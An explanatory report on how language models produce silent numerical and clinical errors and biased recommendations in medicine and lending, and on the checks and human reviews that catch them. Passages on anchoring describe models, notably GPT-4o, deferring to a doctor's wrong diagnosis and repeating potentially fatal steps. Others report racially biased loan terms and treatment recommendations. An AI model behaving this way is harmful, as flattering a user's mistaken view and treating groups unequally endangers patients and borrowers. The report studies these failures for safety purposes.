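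Some labels in a patient's record may matter more than race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a triage audit that compared models' answers with patients' outcomes. The audit found harmful changes in priority when the record mentioned homelessness, substance use, a psychiatric history or frequent visits, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. The wording of a record can also affect the recommendation. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine frontier models all recommended less intensive treatment when the notes used stigmatising language about the patient.

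### Formulas that adjust for race

Sometimes the formula itself contains the bias. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, it gives an eGFR of 54 if he isn't Black and 63 if he is. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so the old equation could delay a Black man's diagnosis. The 2021 version omits race and gives 58 for both men.

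In 2023, Omiye and colleagues found that four leading commercial models repeated debunked claims about race in medicine, as *Same child, different risk* recounts. Some of the models' answers on how to calculate eGFR used race. There seems to be no published repeat of this test on current models, so it is unclear whether they still adjust eGFR for race.

A model that can reproduce the 2021 equation could still return a race-adjusted eGFR. Laboratories used to report two eGFR values, one of them for Black patients, and a model could copy either from an old chart. A hospital's calculator may also be out of date, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites reviews that call for awareness of race correction in clinical algorithms. The hospital could easily run a paired test, changing only the patient's race in a set of notes and checking whether the eGFR rises by 16 percent.

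### Anchoring on the user's opinion

A model's answer can also shift towards an opinion or figure in the prompt, which is called *anchoring*. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku anchored on a user's answer to a cosine problem and worked backwards from it.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied anchoring on doctors' opinions, so they measured errors in diagnosis and treatment rather than numerical errors. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. They gave the models each case first alone, then with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do their own analysis.

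When the list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but didn't fall for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

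The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, including some that expert reviewers judged could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of these potentially fatal steps in at least one run, GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11 percent.

Models that resist bad advice may also resist good advice. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when a doctor argued for it, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97 percent of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis only 6 or 7 percent of the time, but it switched to the right diagnosis only about 27 percent of the time when the doctor corrected it.

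Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the doctor was unsure helped. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones. They also suggest that users ask a compliant model for its answer before sharing their own. This should work for numbers too, though the user may then anchor on the model's figure.

### Variation between models and runs

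The choice of model can change a number even when the prompt stays the same. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models rated 13 qualities, such as how positive or how clear the managers were. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, where 1 means they ranked the calls identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. It was 0.85 for positive tone but only 0.32 for integrity.

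The lowest agreement, 0.23, was on a counting task rather than on ratings of integrity, which are partly a matter of opinion. Without tools, the models had to count specific details, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. Their word counts ranged from a tenth of the true length to three times the true length. When the researchers repeated the task with newer OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

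About a third of the variation in scores came from real differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and the rest came from models reacting differently to particular calls. Averaging all seven models gave a reliable ranking of the calls for ten of the 13 measures, but a reliable score for only five. An investor could use such an average to find the clearest managers, but a rule like "buy if clarity is above 0.7" would be risky because the average depends on which models are in it.

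The models' stated confidence didn't help either. Two models agreed no more often on the calls where both reported high confidence.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, as Gemini sometimes did in the Stanford audit. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, on average, models repeated 32 percent of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5 percent in more than half of the runs. A hospital that tested each case once would miss many of these failures. Developers can remove most of this variation by making a model always choose the most likely next token, but then it tends to make the same mistake every time.

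### Comparison with people

NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha in which people and leading models made the same decisions about risks and trade-offs. The models repeated their decisions much more consistently than people did, but they often reacted more strongly to small changes in the situation. The tasks were not medical or financial, but the result suggests that a model's consistency on identical files does little to predict how it will respond when a name or address changes.

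Human lenders also treat groups differently, but by less than the raw gaps in outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 2023 US lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for a common type of home loan, compared with 5.8 percent of white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that applicants' finances explain most of the racial gaps in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, at least partly because of risks missing from the data. Cook and Kazinnik cite estimates that minority borrowers pay interest rates 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points higher than similar white borrowers do.

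These gaps are close to those Bowen and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo when only applicants' names signaled race (1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest). The comparison is rough because the lending figures are statistical estimates, while the model's come from an experiment. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the model's gaps were several times larger.

Bowen and colleagues also compared the model with real lenders on the same 1,000 approved loans. After adjusting for credit risk, they found no clear racial gap in the lenders' interest rates, or in the model's when the prompt left out race. When the prompt included race, the model suggested rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, although both groups fell behind on payments about as often. The sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.1 points in the lenders' rates.

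Software can reduce some disparities in human decisions without reducing others. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they had the same loan officer, but almost no gaps in loan cost. Automated underwriting, which long predates language models, was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

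A biased model can affect every lender that uses it, not just the files that one biased loan officer handles. But a bank can test a model on thousands of paired files overnight and change the prompt if it finds a gap, which it can't do with its loan officers.

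## Which automatic checks catch wrong numbers before a person sees them?

Each answer needs its own check, because a paired test can reveal bias across a batch of files but not whether the creatinine clearance on a doctor's screen is right. Some checks prevent errors, for example by giving the model the correct formula, and others look for errors in a finished answer. All of them miss errors in the information they rely on, so a calculator given last year's creatinine will return the same outdated clearance, 42.5, every time.

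### Supplying the formula

Putting the formula in the prompt, which Krohn-Grimberghe calls *open-book* prompting, removes most formula errors. It raised GLM-4.6V's score on MedCalc-Bench Verified from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. Step-by-step instructions for extracting the values and calculating added only six correct answers out of 1,100. The score of GLM-4.7, a related model, rose from 36.0 to 85.5 percent on a quarter of the questions.

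The size of the gain is uncertain because both models could run Python code, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes ran code, which would explain why it beat the newer GLM-4.7 when neither had the formula.

The remaining errors were mostly wrong values from the notes and imprecise arithmetic. To estimate how many a stronger model could avoid, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, the 198 failures of the version with step-by-step instructions. It solved 140 of them. Added to that version's 902 right answers, these bring accuracy to 94.7 percent. Accuracy reaches 97.4 percent if 19 failures blamed on the labels or grading and ten ambiguous cases are also counted as correct.

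Both estimates assume that GPT-5.2-Thinking would solve every question that the weaker model got right. This is plausible but untested. If it failed 3 percent of those 902 questions, the lower estimate would drop to 92.3 percent.

The supplied formula also has to be correct. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the formula texts they were giving their models for the same 55 calculators. They found 28 wrong or incomplete, including ten that couldn't produce the benchmark's own answer, and corrected the texts before rerunning the tests. They also had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 calculators, four of which current guidelines have replaced. A model that correctly follows an outdated formula still gives an outdated answer, so a hospital that relies on this safeguard needs someone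 to keep the formulas current.

### Calculators and code

A model with the right formula can still make arithmetic errors, which a calculator prevents. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes a 2025 study in which Goodell and colleagues gave models a purpose-built calculator for each clinical task. Wrong answers fell from 88 to 16 percent for Llama-based agents and from 64 to 4.8 percent for GPT-based agents. The calculators also worked better than reference documents or a general tool for running code, probably because a calculator contains the formula, while a code tool runs whatever formula the model writes.

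Ocampo Osorio and colleagues measured the effect of code separately. They gave models the correct formula and values, then had them either do the arithmetic themselves or write a short program for a computer to run. With code, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 83.5 to 90.5 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 72.0 to 75.3 percent, which could be chance, and Mistral 7B fell from 39.1 to 31.4 percent.

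Code also helped the smaller Qwen model. Its wrong answers fell from 28.0 to 18.0 percent, partly because 6.7 percent of its attempts now produced no valid answer, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. The programs' remaining mistakes included converting units unnecessarily and picking the neighbouring band in a scoring table.

A program that runs without crashing may still be wrong. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write calculators without looking up the rules or repairing faults. None of the programs crashed, but even with correct inputs, 74.5 percent of their answers were right. Looking up the rules and repairing each program against eight worked examples raised this to 94.9 percent. *AgentMD* describes a larger collection of more than 2,000 calculators that a language model wrote from medical abstracts. A sample of 100 of these calculators passed 91.6 percent of their tests.

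Models don't always use the tools they have. *MedMCP-Calc* gave 23 models a patient database, web search and Python, and set them 118 clinical tasks without naming the calculators they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It got 33.9 percent of its results right and ran Python about four times per task. GPT-5 almost never ran Python and got 26.7 percent right. But Llama 3.1 70B ran it more than three times per task and got only 1 percent right, mainly because it rarely chose the right calculator or found the right data.

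These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to use tools. A hospital can also avoid relying on the model to use a tool by having separate software do every final calculation, as Zhong and colleagues did. Their extraction model got 69.5 percent of answers right when it calculated them itself and 86.7 percent with the software.

### Fixed rules

A program can also check values against fixed limits. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical calculation system that checks units and plausibility, and makes the model extract inconsistent values again. How well this works depends on the rule. For the 80-year-old woman whose true clearance is 28.3 mL/min, these rules would catch four of the possible errors:

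| Error | Result, mL/min | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine entered in micromoles per litre (133) | 0.3 | Reject any creatinine above 40 mg/dL |
| Weight entered in pounds (132) | 62.3 | Compare with her last recorded weight |
| Creatinine of 1.0, from an old test | 42.5 | Reject blood tests more than a few days old |
| Factor of 0.85 left out | 33.3 | Recalculate with separate software |

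A simple range check on the result would stop only the first error. A dose limit would miss the others, because 120 mg of enoxaparin a day is the normal treatment dose for someone who weighs 60 kg. The more specific rules catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. For example, a limit on the age of blood tests would reject last month's result for a patient whose kidneys are stable, even if the doctor would use it.

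In finance, the most useful check is often whether the parts add up to the total. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a document on hip implants. The document lists annual demand as 285,995 units, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042 units of three types. Those add up to only 276,609, because the last figure should be 10,428. A one-line program would find this discrepancy every time, although it couldn't identify which of the four numbers was wrong. It would find nothing if all four came from last year's report, because those figures would add up too.

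A program can only compare figures that it can match, but two tables in a clinical trial report may describe the same group of patients in different words. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) presents PROVE, a system that uses a language model to match the labels and ordinary code to check the numbers, including the denominators behind percentages. This division makes sense, but a wrong match would make the code compare the wrong figures.

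*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports a small test in which rule-based checks found all 27 defects that the researchers had inserted, while a language model with one general prompt found 11. Only three of the defects were arithmetic, and the model found two of those. The rules were designed for the same categories of defect that the researchers inserted, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they would catch errors nobody anticipated.

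### Linking each number to its source

Language models sometimes retrieve the right figure and then misquote it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to catch this error before the number appears on screen.

1. The application fetches the official record from a database. The record has an identifier and gives the measure (GDP growth), the country, the year, the value (5.7) and the unit (percent).
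2. The language model writes its answer. It attaches the record's identifier to the number, so that a program can trace where the number is supposed to have come from.
3. A separate program looks up the record and compares the two values under a stated policy. The policy may require an exact match or allow rounding, equivalent forms such as "K" for thousand, or a small difference if the text includes a word like "about".
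4. The display marks the number as verified if it matches. A number that fails gets a warning, and one without an identifier appears with no mark.

An answer of 5.7 passes, but 6 passes only if the policy allows rounding to a whole number, which might suit a news article. For a drug dose, Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match. A correct 5.7 gets no mark if the model writes it without the identifier. The model can't create a mark by typing a tick, because only the display program can add one.

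This removes copying errors from marked numbers, but the model can still choose the wrong record. If it cites last year's blood test and correctly copies the creatinine of 1.0, the number passes. The user might notice the old date by opening the source details. The clearance of 42.5 isn't in the laboratory record, so it would stay unmarked unless the calculator also stored its result as a record.

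Solatorio acknowledges that models may omit identifiers, which would leave many correct numbers unmarked, and that users may take a mark to mean that the whole answer is right.

### Declining to answer

Abstention prevents silent errors but leaves the user without an answer. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues measured both effects with a library of hand-written calculators that covered 22 of the 55 calculator types in MedCalc-Bench Verified and declined all other questions. The table compares the library with Qwen2.5-32B on the 1,100 questions when every method had the correct values. The model's figures are averages over five runs.

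| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written library | 440 | 0 | 660 |
| Model writes code | 996 | 97 | 7 |
| Model does the arithmetic | 918 | 182 | 0 |

The library had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three, at 40 percent, because it often gave no answer. None of the answers it gave were wrong, so a doctor could rely on them, provided the inputs were right.

Somebody still has to do the calculations for the 660 unanswered questions. If people got 7 percent of them wrong, as nurses did on simple dose questions, that would add about 46 errors. The model's code got about 98 of the same 660 questions wrong or left them unanswered. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that abstention reduces errors less than the zero in the table implies.

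Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified library where one exists, using model-written code elsewhere, and abstaining where neither can be trusted. Using the library first and the 32B model's code for the rest got 91.1 percent right, slightly more than the code alone got.

The library's perfect score also depended on correct inputs. When Qwen2.5-32B extracted the values from the notes, accuracy on the 440 covered questions fell to 97.5 percent. The library does not decline to calculate when a wrong value looks valid. The 22 calculators were also relatively easy, since they used laboratory results, body measurements and dates, and included no point-based scores.

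Zhong and colleagues told their extraction model to leave a required value blank if the note didn't support it, but to record a yes-or-no criterion as "false" if the note didn't mention it. A patient whose note doesn't mention diabetes therefore gets no points for diabetes, and the risk score looks complete. This rule tends to make scores too low when notes are incomplete. But doctors rarely list every disease a patient doesn't have, so a system that declined every such case would produce few scores. A safer design would list the criteria it had assumed to be absent.

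### Agreement between models

Many systems ask several models the same question, accept the answer if they agree and send disagreements to a person. This works well for catching random slips, but it misses errors that the models share.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) tested the method on debt covenants, which are loan conditions that may, for example, cap a company's debt at four times its earnings. Four open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families read the same passages from 15,600 annual filings by US companies and judged whether each filing stated a numerical covenant limit. The study therefore measured missed numbers rather than wrong ones. All four models agreed on about 89 percent of filings.

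To check those answers, Gun had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read 420 of the filings in full and settled their disagreements by hand. When all four original models had answered yes, they were right in 138 of 140 cases. But an estimated 5.2 percent (margin of error 2.5 to 9.2 percent) of the filings with a unanimous "no" contained a limit. About one in eight filings with a limit got a "no" from all four models, and a reviewer who saw only disagreements would not have seen them.

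The 5 percent figure depends on a broad definition of a covenant limit. It falls to about 1 percent if we count only plain tests that a borrower must keep meeting, such as a minimum ratio of earnings to interest. The full-text readers were also language models, so they may have missed some limits too.

Gun traced all 16 missed limits in the main sample to rules that the four models shared:

- In eight cases, the prompt hadn't asked for that kind of clause.
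- In five, the clause was outside the passages that the models received.
- In two, the limit was a formula, and the system counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but a program that checked quotations against the source rejected it because the sentence ran across a page break.

A safeguard can create a silent error. In the last case, the quotation check was meant to block invented evidence, but it removed a correct answer from all four models.

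Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error they share, because it doesn't change the difference between the answers. Suppose a company owes $48 million, but $5 million of it appears only in an attachment that neither model received. One model reports $43 million, and the other makes a small additional mistake and reports $44 million. The $1 million difference comes entirely from that additional mistake, so the comparison doesn't reveal the missing $5 million.

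How much a second check helps depends on how often both checks fail on the same error. If the first misses an error with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the probability that both miss it is:

P(both fail) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two failures, and the second term is their covariance, the extra chance that both checks fail together. If the failures are independent, *r* is 0 and only *pq* remains. If each check misses 10 percent of errors, independent checks both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With *r* = 0.3, they both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 percent. The second check then catches 63 percent of the errors that the first missed, instead of 90 percent.

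The real correlation may be higher. Gun also had twelve other models judge 500 documents and compared their answers with the Anthropic model's. Judged against those answers, two models were both wrong between 2.4 and 10.4 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, with a median of 5.5 times. At the median, two checks that each fail 10 percent of the time would both fail 5.5 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.5. Some of the overlap comes from documents that are hard for any reader, and some could come from the Anthropic model's mistakes, although correcting seven of those left the median almost unchanged.

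Using models from different companies may not solve this, because more capable models make more similar errors, according to earlier research cited by Gun. Checks that use different information are more likely to fail independently. A second model that reads the same outdated creatinine result will probably repeat the error, while a program that checks the date of the blood test won't.

### Models as reviewers

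A language model can also review a finished document for mistakes. He and colleagues tested this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 inserted errors of 15 types. Some were numerical, such as wrong units and totals, and others were errors of fact, wording or law.

The study tested nine general models, including GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, and two financial models, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1-7B. GPT-4o did best overall, finding 67 percent of the errors, but only 38 percent of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 48.3. It once wrongly flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a first-quarter report for 2025.

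GPT-4o found 90 percent of the unit errors, such as a project planned to last 180 hours instead of 180 days, and about three quarters of its flags for them were correct. It found only 22 percent of the calculation errors, and about 15 of every 16 flags for them were wrong. No model had an F1 score above 20 for calculation errors. A model trained on many financial documents can often detect a wrong unit because it is unusual in context, but detecting a wrong total requires adding up the parts. Ordinary code is therefore a better choice for checking totals.

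To get credit on the test, a model had to name the type of error as well as find it, so the detection rates understate how often models found errors. GPT-4o had also generated and screened the errors, which may have given it an advantage.

He and colleagues ran the main tests of the GPT models in May 2025. On a smaller English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57 percent of its flags were correct.

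Detection was lower still in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which tested models as reviewers of scientific papers. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Some were numerical, such as changing a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the numbers, figures and references.

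With text alone and no special instruction, Qwen2.5-VL found 1 percent of the numerical contradictions and Pixtral-Large found 36 percent. Part of Pixtral-Large's lead may come from the study's design, since it had also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them. But an author checked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92 percent.

All the models in these two studies are more than a year old, so current ones would probably find more errors. Giving the reviewing model the source may also help. In the Stanford audit of MedCalc-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the patients' notes, and a physician agreed with its assessments in a small sample of seven cases. Access to the source should matter more for silent errors than for the errors the two studies inserted. A careful reader can find an inserted error within the paper, for example when the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 and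 the results give 2.25, but would need the patient's chart to notice that a creatinine of 1.0 is wrong.

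## Do clinicians catch the errors that reach them?

A wrong number that passes automatic checks reaches a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who may be the last person able to stop it. Hardly any experiments have planted silent numerical errors in a language model's output and counted how many clinicians caught. Most studies have instead planted errors of fact or diagnosis, or measured how doctors respond to wrong advice, so they provide only indirect evidence about numerical errors. Detection rates range from about 20% to more than 90%, depending on the kind of error and whether the reviewer had something to compare the output with.

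### Drafts written by AI

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained serious errors, none of them numerical. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error and 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty replies unedited.

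In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

Some physicians edited a faulty reply but left the error in. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it and at most nine sent the reply unedited, so at least four changed something else. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would count those reviews as successes.

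A physician could have recognised all four errors from the patient's message, the draft and ordinary medical knowledge. Those three sources would not be enough to show that a creatinine value was outdated.

Low use of AI drafts doesn't show that clinicians are catching errors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals at a New York health system handled AI-drafted replies over ten months, and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts overall. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, and clinicians may also ignore a draft because it is badly worded or unnecessary.

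A 2026 trial in a children's emergency department did compare errors before and after review, in documents for real patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from ordinary templates or that a language model drafted. They analysed 117 cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, with very different results for two kinds of error:

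- They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record (82 percent).
- They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27 percent).

Both were errors of fact or wording. An abbreviation error might expand "RA" to "rheumatoid arthritis" in a note where it meant "room air". Numerical errors are probably more like these than like invented statements, because a wrong value also replaces a right one and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. If so, the 27 percent figure is more relevant, although it comes from only 22 errors in one department.

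In the same trial, reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But the trial included only 58 AI-drafted documents, too few to rule out a true rate as high as 5 percent.

Editing a model's draft can also produce a better note than writing one from scratch. In a study reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians in South Korea prepared discharge notes for 50 cases both ways. Graders gave the edited notes 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the physicians' own notes 4.20. The edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the model's unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34), so the physicians seem to have cut some useful material along with the errors. These are average ratings, and a note with one wrong dose could still score well if the rest was good.

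### Numbers in dictated notes

The clearest count of numerical errors before and after review comes from a study of speech recognition software that predates today's language models. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 doctors at two US health organisations. The software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the errors at each stage.

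| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Errors in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 63.6% | 468 | 214 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 12 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 | 10 |

The transcriptionists removed 94 percent of the errors in numbers, such as a 17-year-old patient's age recorded as 70. Twelve of these errors remained, and the doctors removed only two of them, although they removed about half of the remaining clinically significant errors of all kinds. Twelve errors are too few for a precise rate, and the doctors may have noticed some and left them because they were harmless.

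Still, the difference between the two groups makes sense. Transcriptionists normally correct a note while listening to the recording, so they can compare every number with its source. The doctors had the text and their memory of the patient, and half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature.

One error that survived every stage involved oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor dictated 5 mg every four hours as needed for pain. The signed note had the correct dose and interval but left out "as needed", so a nurse who followed it literally would give six doses a day, whether or not the patient was in pain.

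In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. AI scribes listen to a consultation and use a language model to draft the note. Transcriptionists made most of the improvement that Zhou and colleagues measured, but a clinician using an AI scribe usually reviews the draft without one. Nobody knows how many of the 468 significant errors the doctors would have caught by themselves.

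O'Kane and colleagues also report a large numerical error from a test of speech recognition in orthodontics. The dictated instruction was to wear a facemask, which corrects the position of the jaws, for at least 16 hours a day, but one system wrote at least ten minutes. An orthodontist who read the note would probably notice that error, but might miss it if the system had written 12 hours. The test measured only the software, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught either mistake.

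Clinicians who check scribes' notes also have to notice what is missing, and a missing dose or test result is hard to find without going back to the conversation. In studies that the review covers, models left out 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences that belonged in the note and invented 1.47 percent of the sentences they wrote. Even in simulations, where clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, clinically important errors still remained.

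### Wrong advice and trained doctors

Diagnosing a patient with a model's help differs from checking a finished draft, because the model's advice can change the doctor's own opinion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether doctors trained in AI resist wrong advice. According to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, participants had to be registered doctors in Pakistan with at least ten hours of instruction in ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice.

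One group of doctors had access to advice that contained errors, and the other to error-free advice. Both groups could choose whether to use it. Patel, a doctor who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy. The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and its first-choice diagnoses were correct 18.3 percentage points less often.

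Both groups had AI advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from flawed advice with the help that correct advice gave the other group. Patel nevertheless presents it as the effect of exposure to AI. If doctors working alone would have scored 78 percent, for example, correct advice would have raised scores by about 7 points and flawed advice would have lowered them by about 7. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no advice.

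The trial shows that trained doctors can still be vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. It also measured diagnostic errors, and a diagnostic score doesn't show how many of the model's errors the doctors recognised.

### Citations that seem to support an error

Many medical AI tools now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how citations affect doctors' decisions. They gave each of 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis or treatment. The study did not test numerical errors.

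Each question had three steps:

1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers, along with the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

When physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may come from simply reconsidering the question, since no group did so without CORA.

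In 48 of the decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (65 percent). The table divides these 48 decisions, and those in which only CORA was right, by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
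|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Resistance to wrong answers was 92 percent without apparent support (95 percent confidence interval 79 to 100 percent) and 34.8 percent with it (17 to 53 percent). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the counts are small.

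The citations may also have caused less of the difference than the table suggests, because the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing citations. The physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's. An experiment that attached good and bad citations at random would settle this. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Its participants were not experts, and it measured their stated trust rather than their decisions.

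Trusting a well-cited answer was also fairly reasonable in this study. When most raters thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when they saw no support.

The physicians would have scored higher by always deferring to CORA. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Always switching to CORA's answer would have been right in 171 of them, while the physicians' final answers were right in 141. But physicians who always deferred would also have accepted every one of CORA's mistakes, making their review pointless as a safety check. Deferring could still be a bad rule, despite the higher average score, if the few remaining errors are dangerous.

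A citation could be even more misleading for a number. When CORA was wrong, no source could truly have supported its answer, so a careful reader could in principle have seen the problem in the cited text. But if a model gave an outdated creatinine of 1.0, a link to last year's blood test would support that number.

### Ratings on a numbered scale

The closest test of whether clinicians catch a wrong number is a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a numbered scale for how suspicious an image looks, and the rating largely decides what happens next. A 2 leads to routine screening, while a 4 usually leads to a biopsy. A wrong rating can therefore look ordinary and still lead to the wrong follow-up.

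*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested rating with each mammogram. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. These figures may slightly understate how often the radiologists noticed an error, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating.

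The researchers simulated the suggestions rather than taking them from a language model. The radiologists also had the evidence they needed in front of them, which a doctor reading a creatinine clearance usually does not. But rating a mammogram takes judgement, and specialists can disagree about a borderline image. A doctor who opens the laboratory results only has to read the date on a blood test, and so has a good chance of finding that error.

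*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a newer simulation that did use a language model's estimates, with written cases instead of images. The participants were radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) at two levels of experience. Those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. With only 20 residents, that ratio is almost certainly imprecise, but the direction of the effect matches the results by experience in the Dratsch study.

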